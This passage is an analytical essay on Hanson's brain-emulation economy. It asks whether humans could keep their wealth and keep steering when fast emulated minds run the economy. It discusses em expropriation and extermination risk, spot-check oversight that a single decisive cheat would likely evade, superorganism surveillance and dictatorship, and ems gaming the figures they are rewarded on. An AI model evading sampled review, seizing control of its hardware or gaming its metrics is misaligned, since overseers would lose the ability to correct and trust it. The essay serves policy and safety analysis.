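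Caplan also thinks such sudden wealth would be a big event in itself. He asks how happy people would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and status competition. Nobody in the exchange answers him. Hanson expects ems to feel grateful to humans but not to respect them.

### People who start with nothing

People who own no capital would gain nothing from a 1,900-fold increase in its value. Caplan once summed up Hanson's future as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon expected growing plenty, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold wages down to subsistence. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that this meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which was Karl Marx's forecast.

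A human with no assets would be worse off than an em. An em's wage would at least cover the cost of its hardware, but the same wage might not be enough to feed a human.

A reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that demand for human labour would fall to zero so soon after the first em, and expected humans to lose only the work that doesn't need a body. Newly rich owners might also pay extra for a human nurse or waiter. That would help some people for a time, though Hanson expects ems' advantage over humans to keep growing.

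Hanson advises people to hold assets or insurance before the change begins, because the transition could take just five years. They might need very little. If assets double every month and prices hold steady, someone with seven weeks' living costs invested in the em economy never runs out of money. But if she loses her job while output is still doubling once a year, she needs more than 17 months' living costs.

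Rescuing everyone would therefore cost little compared with what the owners of capital would gain. But somebody would have to provide the money very early, just when a government that relied on taxing human wages would be losing its revenue.

### Would ems respect human property?

Hanson's argument that ems would leave human wealth alone starts from their own need for laws that let them trust contracts and keep savings. If humans hold property under the same laws, ems who confiscated it would show every other owner that those laws can fail. Rich ems would therefore defend human property to protect their own. Hanson points out that we don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly for this reason and partly because we have ties to them.

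In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares the situation to choosing a country to retire in. You'd have few skills to offer the locals, so you would mostly care whether they were law-abiding enough to respect your property, and care much less about what else they valued. The legal scholar Peter Salib has since made a related argument about AI in general. In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), he proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people, because he thinks this would make them less likely to attack humanity.

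Alexander suggests that humans might also have allies in retired ems, who would have savings and run slowly, much as humans do. Like older Americans today, retired ems might win political influence out of proportion to their numbers.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is that ems could easily tell humans apart from themselves. Another reader of Overcoming Bias argued that robots could unite around a difference much clearer than any that divides people now. Ems might then take human property without making other ems fear for their own. Uganda's government expelled most of the country's Asian minority in 1972 and seized their businesses. The economy suffered badly, as the argument would predict, but the risk of that damage didn't prevent the expulsion.

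If humans started with 90% of all wealth, the 1.1-month case would leave them with about 20% after two years. Seizing all of it would make ems a quarter richer. Ordinary growth would do the same in ten days, so ems would seem to have little reason to steal it. But ten days is 27 years to a kilo-em, and people have started wars over less than a quarter of the world's wealth.

Caplan's main objection is that ems live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he puts the chance per human year at around 40%.

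That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. A kilo-em lives through a thousand years in one calendar year, so each generation would last only ten of those years. The risk is 18% a year if generations last 25 years, and 5% if they last a century. The calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened before. If the danger depends mostly on whether the two groups set up sound institutions at the start, ems who had respected human property for five hundred years would probably go on doing so. Caplan thinks the risk would rise instead, as ems lost their ties to humans and developed a separate identity.

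Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry. He added that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era. Caplan asked whether his own argument was wrong, and if so why. After a public debate later that year, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" 30%, and wasn't sure what he had said.

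The period after the em era may be no safer. In a comment on Alexander's review, Daniel Kokotajlo expected ems to build a superintelligent AI after about two years, while competing fiercely with one another. He thought their speed would make it easier to take care over safety, but that humans would depend on at least one such AI having decent values and on most factions keeping to the spirit of the law.

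### How humans would look to faster minds

Even a human whose property was safe would live at a very different pace from the ems who managed it. The table shows how much time a kilo-em experiences during some ordinary stretches of human life.

| What a human does | Clock time | Kilo-em's time | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a sentence | 5 seconds | 83 minutes | almost none |
| Reads a briefing | 10 minutes | 7 days | 0.02% |
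| Sleeps | 8 hours | 11 months | 0.8% |
| Lives one day | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 2.3% |
| Takes a holiday | 2 weeks | 38 years | 38% |
| Serves a term of office | 4 years | 4,000 years | the em era would end first |

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates a gap like this with a video of people on a railway platform, slowed down until they hardly move. He asks viewers to imagine a year in which AI all over the world acts 10 million times faster than we do. He writes that humans would be "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" objects to such machines, which could take them apart for fuel.

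Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed roughly half of them the video. His impression from these conversations, which were not an experiment, was that those who saw it spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas of how things could go wrong.

His figure of 10 million times human speed is ten thousand times the speed of a kilo-em. A person crosses a five-metre room in under four seconds. One commenter worked out that the film runs about 26 times slower than life, which would stretch the walk to a minute and a half. To a kilo-em, the walk would seem to take an hour, so we would look maddeningly slow but still visibly moving. To a mind running at 10 million times human speed, it would seem to take more than a year.

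Several commenters said that fast minds would still face delays when they moved objects or dealt with people. One gave the example of a military drone, which would need 10,000 times the energy to move 100 times faster. Another answered that whoever found a way around slow humans would have an advantage over rivals who didn't.

The comparison with plants misses other differences when the fast minds are ems. The first ems would remember being human and might have human relatives. Humans, unlike plants, can own server farms and sue. Ems can also change hardware to slow down enough to talk with humans, which we can't do with plants.

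An em that slows down to talk to us misses what its colleagues do in the meantime. If a kilo-em spent an hour at human speed, its colleagues would live through six weeks, so it would probably send a copy instead.

One reader complained that Critch's framing encourages people to think of AI as "human-but-faster", when an AI's whole way of understanding the world might differ from ours. That criticism is fair for AI in general, but "human-but-faster" is almost the definition of a kilo-em.

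### Following the news at one-thousandth speed

A human couldn't watch the em world as it happened, but she might still read about it afterward. If she read for two hours a day, she would get through about 30,000 words. A kilo-em experiences 2.7 years in a day, so she could read 11,000 words about each em year, which is enough for a decent account of the main events. She would fall only a week of em time behind during a ten-minute briefing, but almost a year behind during a night's sleep.

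She would also have to trust whoever wrote the briefing. Hanson describes a device he calls a safe, which ems could use to vouch for a claim without revealing the secret evidence behind it. Two ems each put a short-lived copy of themselves inside, one copy shows the other the evidence, and a single yes or no comes out. A human might use a safe through an em she trusted, perhaps a copy of a relative. She would learn whether to believe the claim, but she wouldn't see the evidence for it.

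She might learn more in less time from prices. Hanson expects ems to make wide use of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price of a bet gives an estimate of the event's probability. A human could easily check the odds that ems would confiscate human property this week. But if those odds rose from 2% to 60% over a month of em time, the rise would take only 43 minutes of human time, and she might miss it.

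Sampling would work well even with a huge population of ems. A random poll of 1,000 ems has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether there are a million ems or a trillion. Most ems would be copies of only a thousand or so people, so a thousand human interviewers could meet a copy of each person in an hour, if the ems agreed to slow down.

Hanson calculates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves about every five subjective minutes, and he expects courts to use these copies to establish what somebody knew or intended. A decision an em made yesterday could be nearly three years old to that em, but a human who wanted to understand it could ask to question a copy saved on the afternoon it was made.

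None of this would let her check the technical work herself. An em engineer could explain why it had redesigned the power grid, and she might believe the explanation, but she would need help from other ems to verify a design that took a team two hundred subjective years.

### Would ems still be like us?

Someone questioning an em would at least know roughly what kind of answers to expect, because ems would have ambitions, friendships and grudges, which humans have long practice in recognising. A de novo AI, not copied from a human mind, might have goals we have no words for, so a truthful summary of its reasons might mean little to us.

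Time would not necessarily make ems strange to us. Hanson warns that people in other eras differ from us more than we think, but Caplan sees human nature as largely constant and says ancient Roman historians make more sense to him than modern ones. Those historians lived about two thousand years ago, and kilo-ems would experience that much time in two calendar years.

Deliberate changes worry Alexander more. He thinks even the limited tweaks Hanson allows would strip out most of what is human about ems. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of an em's brain without bodily side effects, or directly control the em's sense of reward. He expects ems to end up as cogs that "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay". He still finds it plausible that humans could survive alongside them for a while, living on their investments in enclaves like those of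 the Amish.

Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits are more useful at work than they seem. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and workers who attend only to their task often lose out to those who build relationships. This argument is convincing for managers and inventors but less so for an em who exists for an hour to check one drawing, and Hanson expects such short-lived copies to do most of the work.

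Caplan reaches a conclusion close to Alexander's for a different reason. He argues that humans would decide which brains to copy first and would choose docile ones. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says he read up on the economics of slavery and found no support for the claim that ems would be too docile to have human-like personalities.

Caplan expects ems to be docile, in which case he thinks humans would stay in charge and enjoy immense prosperity. But if ems are psychologically human, he expects them to do terrible things to the first generation of humans they meet.

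Humans might still get some warning because they understand ems. They know how resentment of rich landlords builds up, and could look for it in what ems wrote and how they voted. Faces would be a less reliable guide, because Hanson expects ems to use software that hides their feelings from outsiders. And if kilo-ems spent a subjective year planning a conspiracy, less than nine hours would pass for humans.

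## Could biological humans still steer?

To steer an economy, people have to notice that something has changed, decide on a response, and carry it out before the situation changes again. Stopping a plot that kilo-ems had hatched in nine hours would take the same three steps, so uncovering it wouldn't be enough.

Call the total time these stages take *L*. If output doubles every *T*, then between the original change and the response to it, output grows by a factor of

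2^(*L*/*T*)

A three-month delay hardly matters when output doubles every 15 years, because output grows by only about 1% in that time, but if output doubles every month, it grows eightfold during the same delay. The effect depends only on the ratio of the delay, *L*, to the doubling time, *T*, so people who wanted to keep control could either make decisions faster or slow economic growth.

### What today's delays would mean

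Governments notice booms and slumps largely through quarterly output figures. Statistics offices usually publish a first estimate about a month after the quarter ends, so the activity it describes is, on average, two and a half months old. If the economy were doubling every month, it would have grown 5.7-fold since then. Officials could instead watch electricity use, which grid operators measure continuously, so noticing is probably the easiest stage to speed up.

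A yearly budget is harder to fix. If a ministry starts drafting it six months before the year begins, 18 months pass between the first draft and the last payment. If parliament gives the inspectors of em data centres a fixed sum worth 1% of output on the first day of the year, it would be worth only about one part in 400,000 of output by the last day. Parliament could avoid this by promising the inspectors a share of output instead of a fixed sum.

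New laws take longer still. The European Union's AI Act began with policy papers from 2018, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). The Council of the EU records that the European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives 1 August 2024 as the date it took effect, about 39 months later. In *Application of the AI Act*, the Belgian regulator BIPT expects the law to apply in full only from 2 August 2028, four years after it took effect.

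| Delay | *L* | Output grows by a factor of, if it doubles every 15 years | ... every year | ... every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly output figures | 2.5 months | 1.01 | 1.16 | 5.7 |
| Yearly budget, first draft to last payment | 18 months | 1.07 | 2.8 | 262,144 |
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 1.16 | 9.7 | about 700 billion |
| AI Act, proposal to full application | 87 months | 1.4 | 155 | far beyond physical limits |

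Some of this delay came mostly from procedure rather than hard choices. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act's content in December 2023, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) lists three more votes, a legal and linguistic check, and formal adoption after that. Those steps took at least seven months. An economy that doubled every month would have grown more than a hundredfold in that time.

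Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two, so the larger numbers in the last column aren't forecasts. A law that took three years to make would come into force after the era ended. If the Commission had proposed the AI Act on the first day of a two-year em era, the Council would have settled its negotiating position after about 19 months, and Parliament would still have been working on its position when the era ended.

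Output now doubles about every 15 years, so a law that takes three years to pass takes a fifth of the doubling time. If output doubled every month, lawmakers would have to pass the law in about six days to keep the same ratio. They can work that fast in an emergency. The British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 six days after ministers introduced it, though officials had drafted much of it years earlier in case of a flu pandemic. But even in six days, kilo-ems, which think a thousand times faster than humans, would have about 16 subjective years to look for ways round the law.

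Growth makes only some laws out of date. A ban on murder works as well in an economy 4,096 times larger, but a limit on the number of data centres in a city might be useless within weeks. The formula gives how much the economy grows while people decide, and some of that growth may just be more of what already exists.

### A century squeezed into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a similar problem with AI in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI that can replace human researchers would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Astronauts walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months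 later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they'd had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from what doesn't speed up, above all human thought and conversation. They suggest imagining a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

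An em economy could leave humans even less time to react. If half its growth came from innovation, each year would bring about 90 years of innovation at today's pace, nine times faster than a century in a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would then last under three and a half hours, and people would have 11 waking minutes for each day's worth of events. But kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, would have nearly five subjective months to think during those three and a half hours, so the obvious solution is to have a team of them as advisers and let them do the thinking.

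MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a version of this idea, in which people only need to make sure that a superintelligent AI shares our goals, and can then leave everything else to it. They accept it for some problems. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They think it fails for others, for several reasons:

- Some dangers come before the help does. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any better AI built there later would belong to that group.
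- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but whoever has already won has no reason to share.
- Treaties, elections and human education take years, and good advice might not shorten them much.
- Leaders may be unable or unwilling to use the advice. Secrecy and procurement rules already keep civil servants from using the best AI for sensitive work, and politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty.

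Most of this applies to ems too. A president who wanted a trusted kilo-em adviser on the first day of the em era would have to decide long beforehand whose brain to scan, and whether a copy of someone with a security clearance would also be cleared.

### Deciding in advance

People could skip most of the deciding stage by agreeing on rules before growth took off. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a clearly defined trigger, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning research. The trigger is meant to stop people from getting used to each small step and never responding to the overall change.

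A trigger for limiting ems would have to go off well before they reach the limit. Suppose a government wants em hardware to use no more than 16% of today's electricity supply, and needs three months to enforce the limit. If use doubles every month, it grows eightfold in that time, so the government has to act when use reaches 2%. If use instead doubles every three weeks, it grows 20-fold in three months and reaches about 40%. The government can guard against this by setting the trigger lower, but then the rule may take effect when ems have barely started to be useful, and their owners will lobby to repeal it.

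This approach depends on a legislature acting before any emergency, and later on the cooperation of whoever measures the electricity and enforces the limit. Lawmakers must also foresee the right problem. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose AI models before the bill passed. They had time because the world economy grew by only a few per cent in the meantime. A rule left unrevised for one month of the em era would have to withstand 83 subjective years of scrutiny from kilo-em lawyers.

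### Limits on copying

The most direct way to lengthen the doubling time is to limit the number of new ems. If a country licensed only 5% more ems each year, labour would again be the input that factories couldn't make, and growth would fall back towards its old pace.

Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. An illegal copy requires one computer, and nobody has to feed, house or hide a body. Short-lived em police officers could make searches less intrusive, he says, because they could look through private records, report only the crimes they found, and then end without revealing anything else they had seen.

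One country acting alone would probably fail to limit growth. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that a country allowing unrestricted growth would soon gain so much economic and military power that others would drop their own rules or lose the ability to resist. Suppose a country with 1% of world output rejects the limits and doubles its output every month, while everyone else's output doubles every year. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in just over seven months. The EU took about that long to finish the AI Act after its negotiators had agreed on it.

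The other countries could slow it down a great deal by refusing to sell it chips and machinery. But nearly all of them would have to cooperate, including those that would profit most from selling.

### Limits on speed

A speed limit on ems would do much less to slow the economy, because slower ems are proportionally cheaper to run. Output could still double every month even if every em thought at human speed.

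Limiting ems to human speed would make them easier to watch. Conspirators who needed a subjective year to plan something would take a calendar year, and a human could follow their meetings in real time. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures in his scenario, and economists usually cite market failures to justify a tax or a limit.

Most firms would lose little by obeying a speed limit on ems. The temptation to break it would be greatest in war, financial trading and computer security, where being first is valuable. These are also the activities in which humans would most want ems to slow down. Every country with a serious army would have to agree to the limit and allow inspections.

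If a speed limit held ems to human speed, they would be as bewildered as we would by an economy that doubled every month. Humans might catch up with the ems, but then nobody would understand what was going on.

### Chip plants and power stations

Chip plants and power stations take longer to build than ems take to copy, and they are much harder to hide. Hanson's em cities would be especially conspicuous, since cooling pipes would fill about half their volume.

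Suppose inspectors have to spend a month checking each new generation of factories before it starts work, and the owners can't use the wait to prepare the next generation. Output that would have doubled every month now doubles every two months, so it grows 64-fold in a year instead of 4,096-fold. To slow growth to one doubling a year, the inspectors would have to hold each generation for 11 months, which would make human review the main limit on growth.

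Controlling the chip supply requires fewer people to cooperate than a ban on copying does. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, currently makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chip plants rely on, and only a few countries have such plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to spread data centres and chip supply among themselves, mainly so that no small group can take control of AI. That would also give several governments a veto.

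But today's chip plants take years to build. Output can double every month only if ems have learned to build them in weeks, presumably in more places and with different machines, so growth itself would weaken the control. Better software would weaken it too. If engineers cut the computing each em needs by a factor of a thousand, as Hanson thinks they might, existing chips could run a thousand times as many ems without any new factories.

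Delay might be dangerous partly because computers keep getting cheaper. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that brain emulation is broadly safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. A ten-year ban on emulation research that left hardware unrestricted could therefore backfire. If computing halved in price every two years during the ban, the same money would buy 32 times as many emulations when it ended. To prevent this, a ban would also have to cover chips, in which far more people have a stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that starting rapid AI-driven growth earlier could stretch it out and lower its peak.

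### Counting work instead of months

Humans could also keep up with the economy by delegating most of their decisions. *Superintelligence* treats a slow takeoff as safer because people have more time to respond. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against measuring takeoff in calendar time. It proposes measuring how much useful work humanity can do on AI alignment (making an AI's goals match ours) between human-level AI and superintelligence.

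In the post's main example, which is close to Hanson's scenario, the first human-level AI consists of simulated humans who still share humanity's goals. Humanity as a whole can then think much faster, and the takeoff could be fully under control even if it lasted only a few days. The post suggests some rough measures, such as the number of AI safety papers published before superintelligence arrives, and calls for better ones.

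By this standard the em era would be very long. A thousand kilo-ems could do about 830,000 years of research in the ten months that Hanson expects before smarter AI becomes possible. We would need a million human researchers to match them in the same time.

A reader of the post objects that people's capacity for work changes unpredictably, especially in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War. The reader also argues that nobody knows how much alignment work is enough, so we can't tell whether 830,000 years would be plenty or a small fraction of what was needed. The reader concludes that we should probably want more calendar time anyway.

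Ems who try to make AI more powerful run just as fast as those who try to make it safe, and more people might pay for them. If both kinds of research speed up a thousandfold, safety researchers get much more done before superintelligence arrives, but their share of the total effort is unchanged. Ems would improve the odds of a safe outcome only if they raised safety's share, or if safety research depends more than other AI research on long thought and less on experiments.

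Some people think biological humans could still steer. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Salamon based on joint work with Shulman, argues that emulation isn't a stable stopping point but may help people build safe AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, adds that an AI is probably easier to control if the minds in charge of it are closer to it in ability.

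*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is much more sceptical. It argues that emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that they tell us little about human values that we couldn't learn more easily from people and language models. It finds them valuable mostly in the narrow case where a worldwide moratorium holds AI back until emulation is ready. The paper seems right that AI would otherwise come first, given how far ahead it is. If emulations did come first, though, their safety work would be useful even if they were no more trustworthy than the average person, because other people could check it.

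The proposal relies most heavily on its assumption that the simulated humans still share humanity's goals. In that case, it hardly matters whether the people in control are biological. But 830,000 years of work by simulated humans with different goals could make things worse.

### Years between instructions

If a human appoints a loyal kilo-em to manage her affairs and gives it instructions once a day, the em waits 2.7 subjective years between instructions, or 19 years if she gives them weekly.

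The directors of the East India Company had a milder version of this problem, because they and their officials in India thought at the same speed. In the eighteenth century, a letter from London usually took around six months to reach Calcutta, and the reply took about as long. The officials fought wars that the directors hadn't ordered, and they had already taken the territory by the time London objected.

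Random checks would catch repeated misconduct more reliably than a single offence. If a kilo-em makes one important decision each subjective day, it makes a thousand in 24 hours of clock time. A human who needs ten minutes for each could review 48 in a working day, or about 5%. An em that stole a little money in a hundred separate decisions would almost certainly be caught at least once. But an em that needed to cheat only once, for instance to give itself control of the data centre, would have a 95% chance of getting away with it.

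Even an honest em might change over time, and it would eventually become too inflexible for the job. If each kilo-em serves for a subjective century, a new manager takes over about every five weeks. Left to themselves, the ems would choose and train their own successors, and after two years the twentieth manager might have only a faint idea of what the human originally wanted.

However, five weeks is a manageable interval for a human. She could insist on appointing each new manager, and choose a copy saved before the em era began, which would remember her and the world she lived in. The copy would then have to catch up on everything its predecessors had done, partly by reading records they had written. Any changes they had made to the institution would also remain.

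### Armies of identical minds

Shulman's paper on superorganisms takes the idea of restarting from a saved copy much further. A *superorganism*, in his sense, is a group of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Each member agrees to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved mind, before its values have time to drift. A kilo-em replaced every subjective week would be replaced every ten minutes of clock time.

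He thinks competition would favour such groups. They could save a worker at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might raise productivity severalfold. They could also try different training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Ems who minded dying would be worse at all of this, and where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest disadvantage might drive them out of the market.

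Copying minds could help humans who want to steer. A government could test one mind exhaustively and then staff a police force with copies of it. Shulman suggests that two countries that didn't trust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams made up of copies from both sides. Each member could raise the alarm if the other side cheated. The teams would send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden codes. They would also regularly return to their saved states so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. Such teams might provide the surveillance that a worldwide limit on copying would need.

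The same methods could also support a permanent dictatorship. Shulman imagines a loyal copy watching each of the other residents, with no risk that the watchers would ever change their minds. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and a superorganism would remove that check.

War might also become more likely. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A country of self-interested people would never risk that, but a superorganism could treat the loss much like its routine daily deletions, since it could copy the survivors as soon as it had new hardware.

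Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder and has more drawbacks than Shulman thinks. Successful organisms and organisations enforce loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one, so a firm, for example, is more united than a nation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. A group that keeps going back to one saved copy therefore gives up much of its ability to innovate. He also thinks ems could get most of the benefits from property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an em could agree that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware, without any devotion to a larger group.

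He makes a good case that ordinary em firms wouldn't turn into superorganisms, but his argument is less reassuring about governments. A dictator may be happy to give up some growth for total loyalty. If the country's output then doubled every 1.1 months while its rivals' doubled every month, its size relative to theirs would fall by more than half in a year, so it would lose out to them quite quickly. But if it had already conquered its rivals, nobody would be left to overtake it.

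Shulman advises influencing the first ems through careful selection, testing and upbringing, because later ones might descend from them. Humans would do most of their steering before the economy's first doubling, when they chose whose minds to copy.

### Who controls the computers?

None of these arrangements works if an attacker can break into the computers that ems run on. A thief who copied a human's trusted manager could question it in private, or test a thousand lies on a thousand copies to find a lie that it believed. If a police force restarted its officers from a saved mind every ten minutes, an intruder could alter that mind to make every officer loyal to somebody else.

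Eckersley and Sandberg's assessment centres on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but expect it to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. An attacker who captured a data centre today would get some machines and their data. In an em economy, the attacker would also get a workforce that could help capture other data centres.

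Security also affects whether developers should share their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness, with free and open-source software. Choosing openness early is risky because developers can't withdraw a published method if computers turn out to be insecure. They could instead wait to publish until they know the computers are secure.

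### Mixing human and em institutions

Hanson recommends mixing em and human institutions. This extends his argument about property to courts, banks and companies. Ems would be less likely to neglect these institutions if they used them too, and humans would have colleagues inside them who worked at em speed.

Sharing the vote with ems would be difficult. If every em had one vote, whoever made the most copies would win, a problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse also see with votes for AI systems. Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed could work, though they would need intrusive monitoring. A kilo-em would then have a thousand votes, and 8 million kilo-ems could have as many votes as the whole human population. Once there were 10 billion kilo-ems, humans would have less than 0.1% of the vote. To keep a lasting share of power, biological humans would need reserved seats or a veto, and ems would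 have to keep respecting that arrangement.

Decision markets, which are prediction markets on what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, would make better use of slow voters. Humans could choose a goal, such as their own health or the safety of their homes, and fast ems could bet on how best to achieve it. Humans might need to revise the goal only every few years, even if the bets changed every second. They would still have to prevent tampering with the measure of success, because ems rewarded for good figures on human health might find it easier to manipulate the figures than to cure people.

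Courts could divide their work by speed as well. Em judges could settle ordinary cases within minutes, while a human panel kept a veto over a short list of irreversible actions, such as erasing the last archive of saved minds or launching a nuclear weapon. If the panel took a day over each case, the economy would grow by about 2.3% while it deliberated, a delay worth accepting to avoid a permanent mistake. But the kilo-ems involved would experience that day as a 2.7-year wait, so the list would have to be very short if humans wanted them to keep submitting cases.
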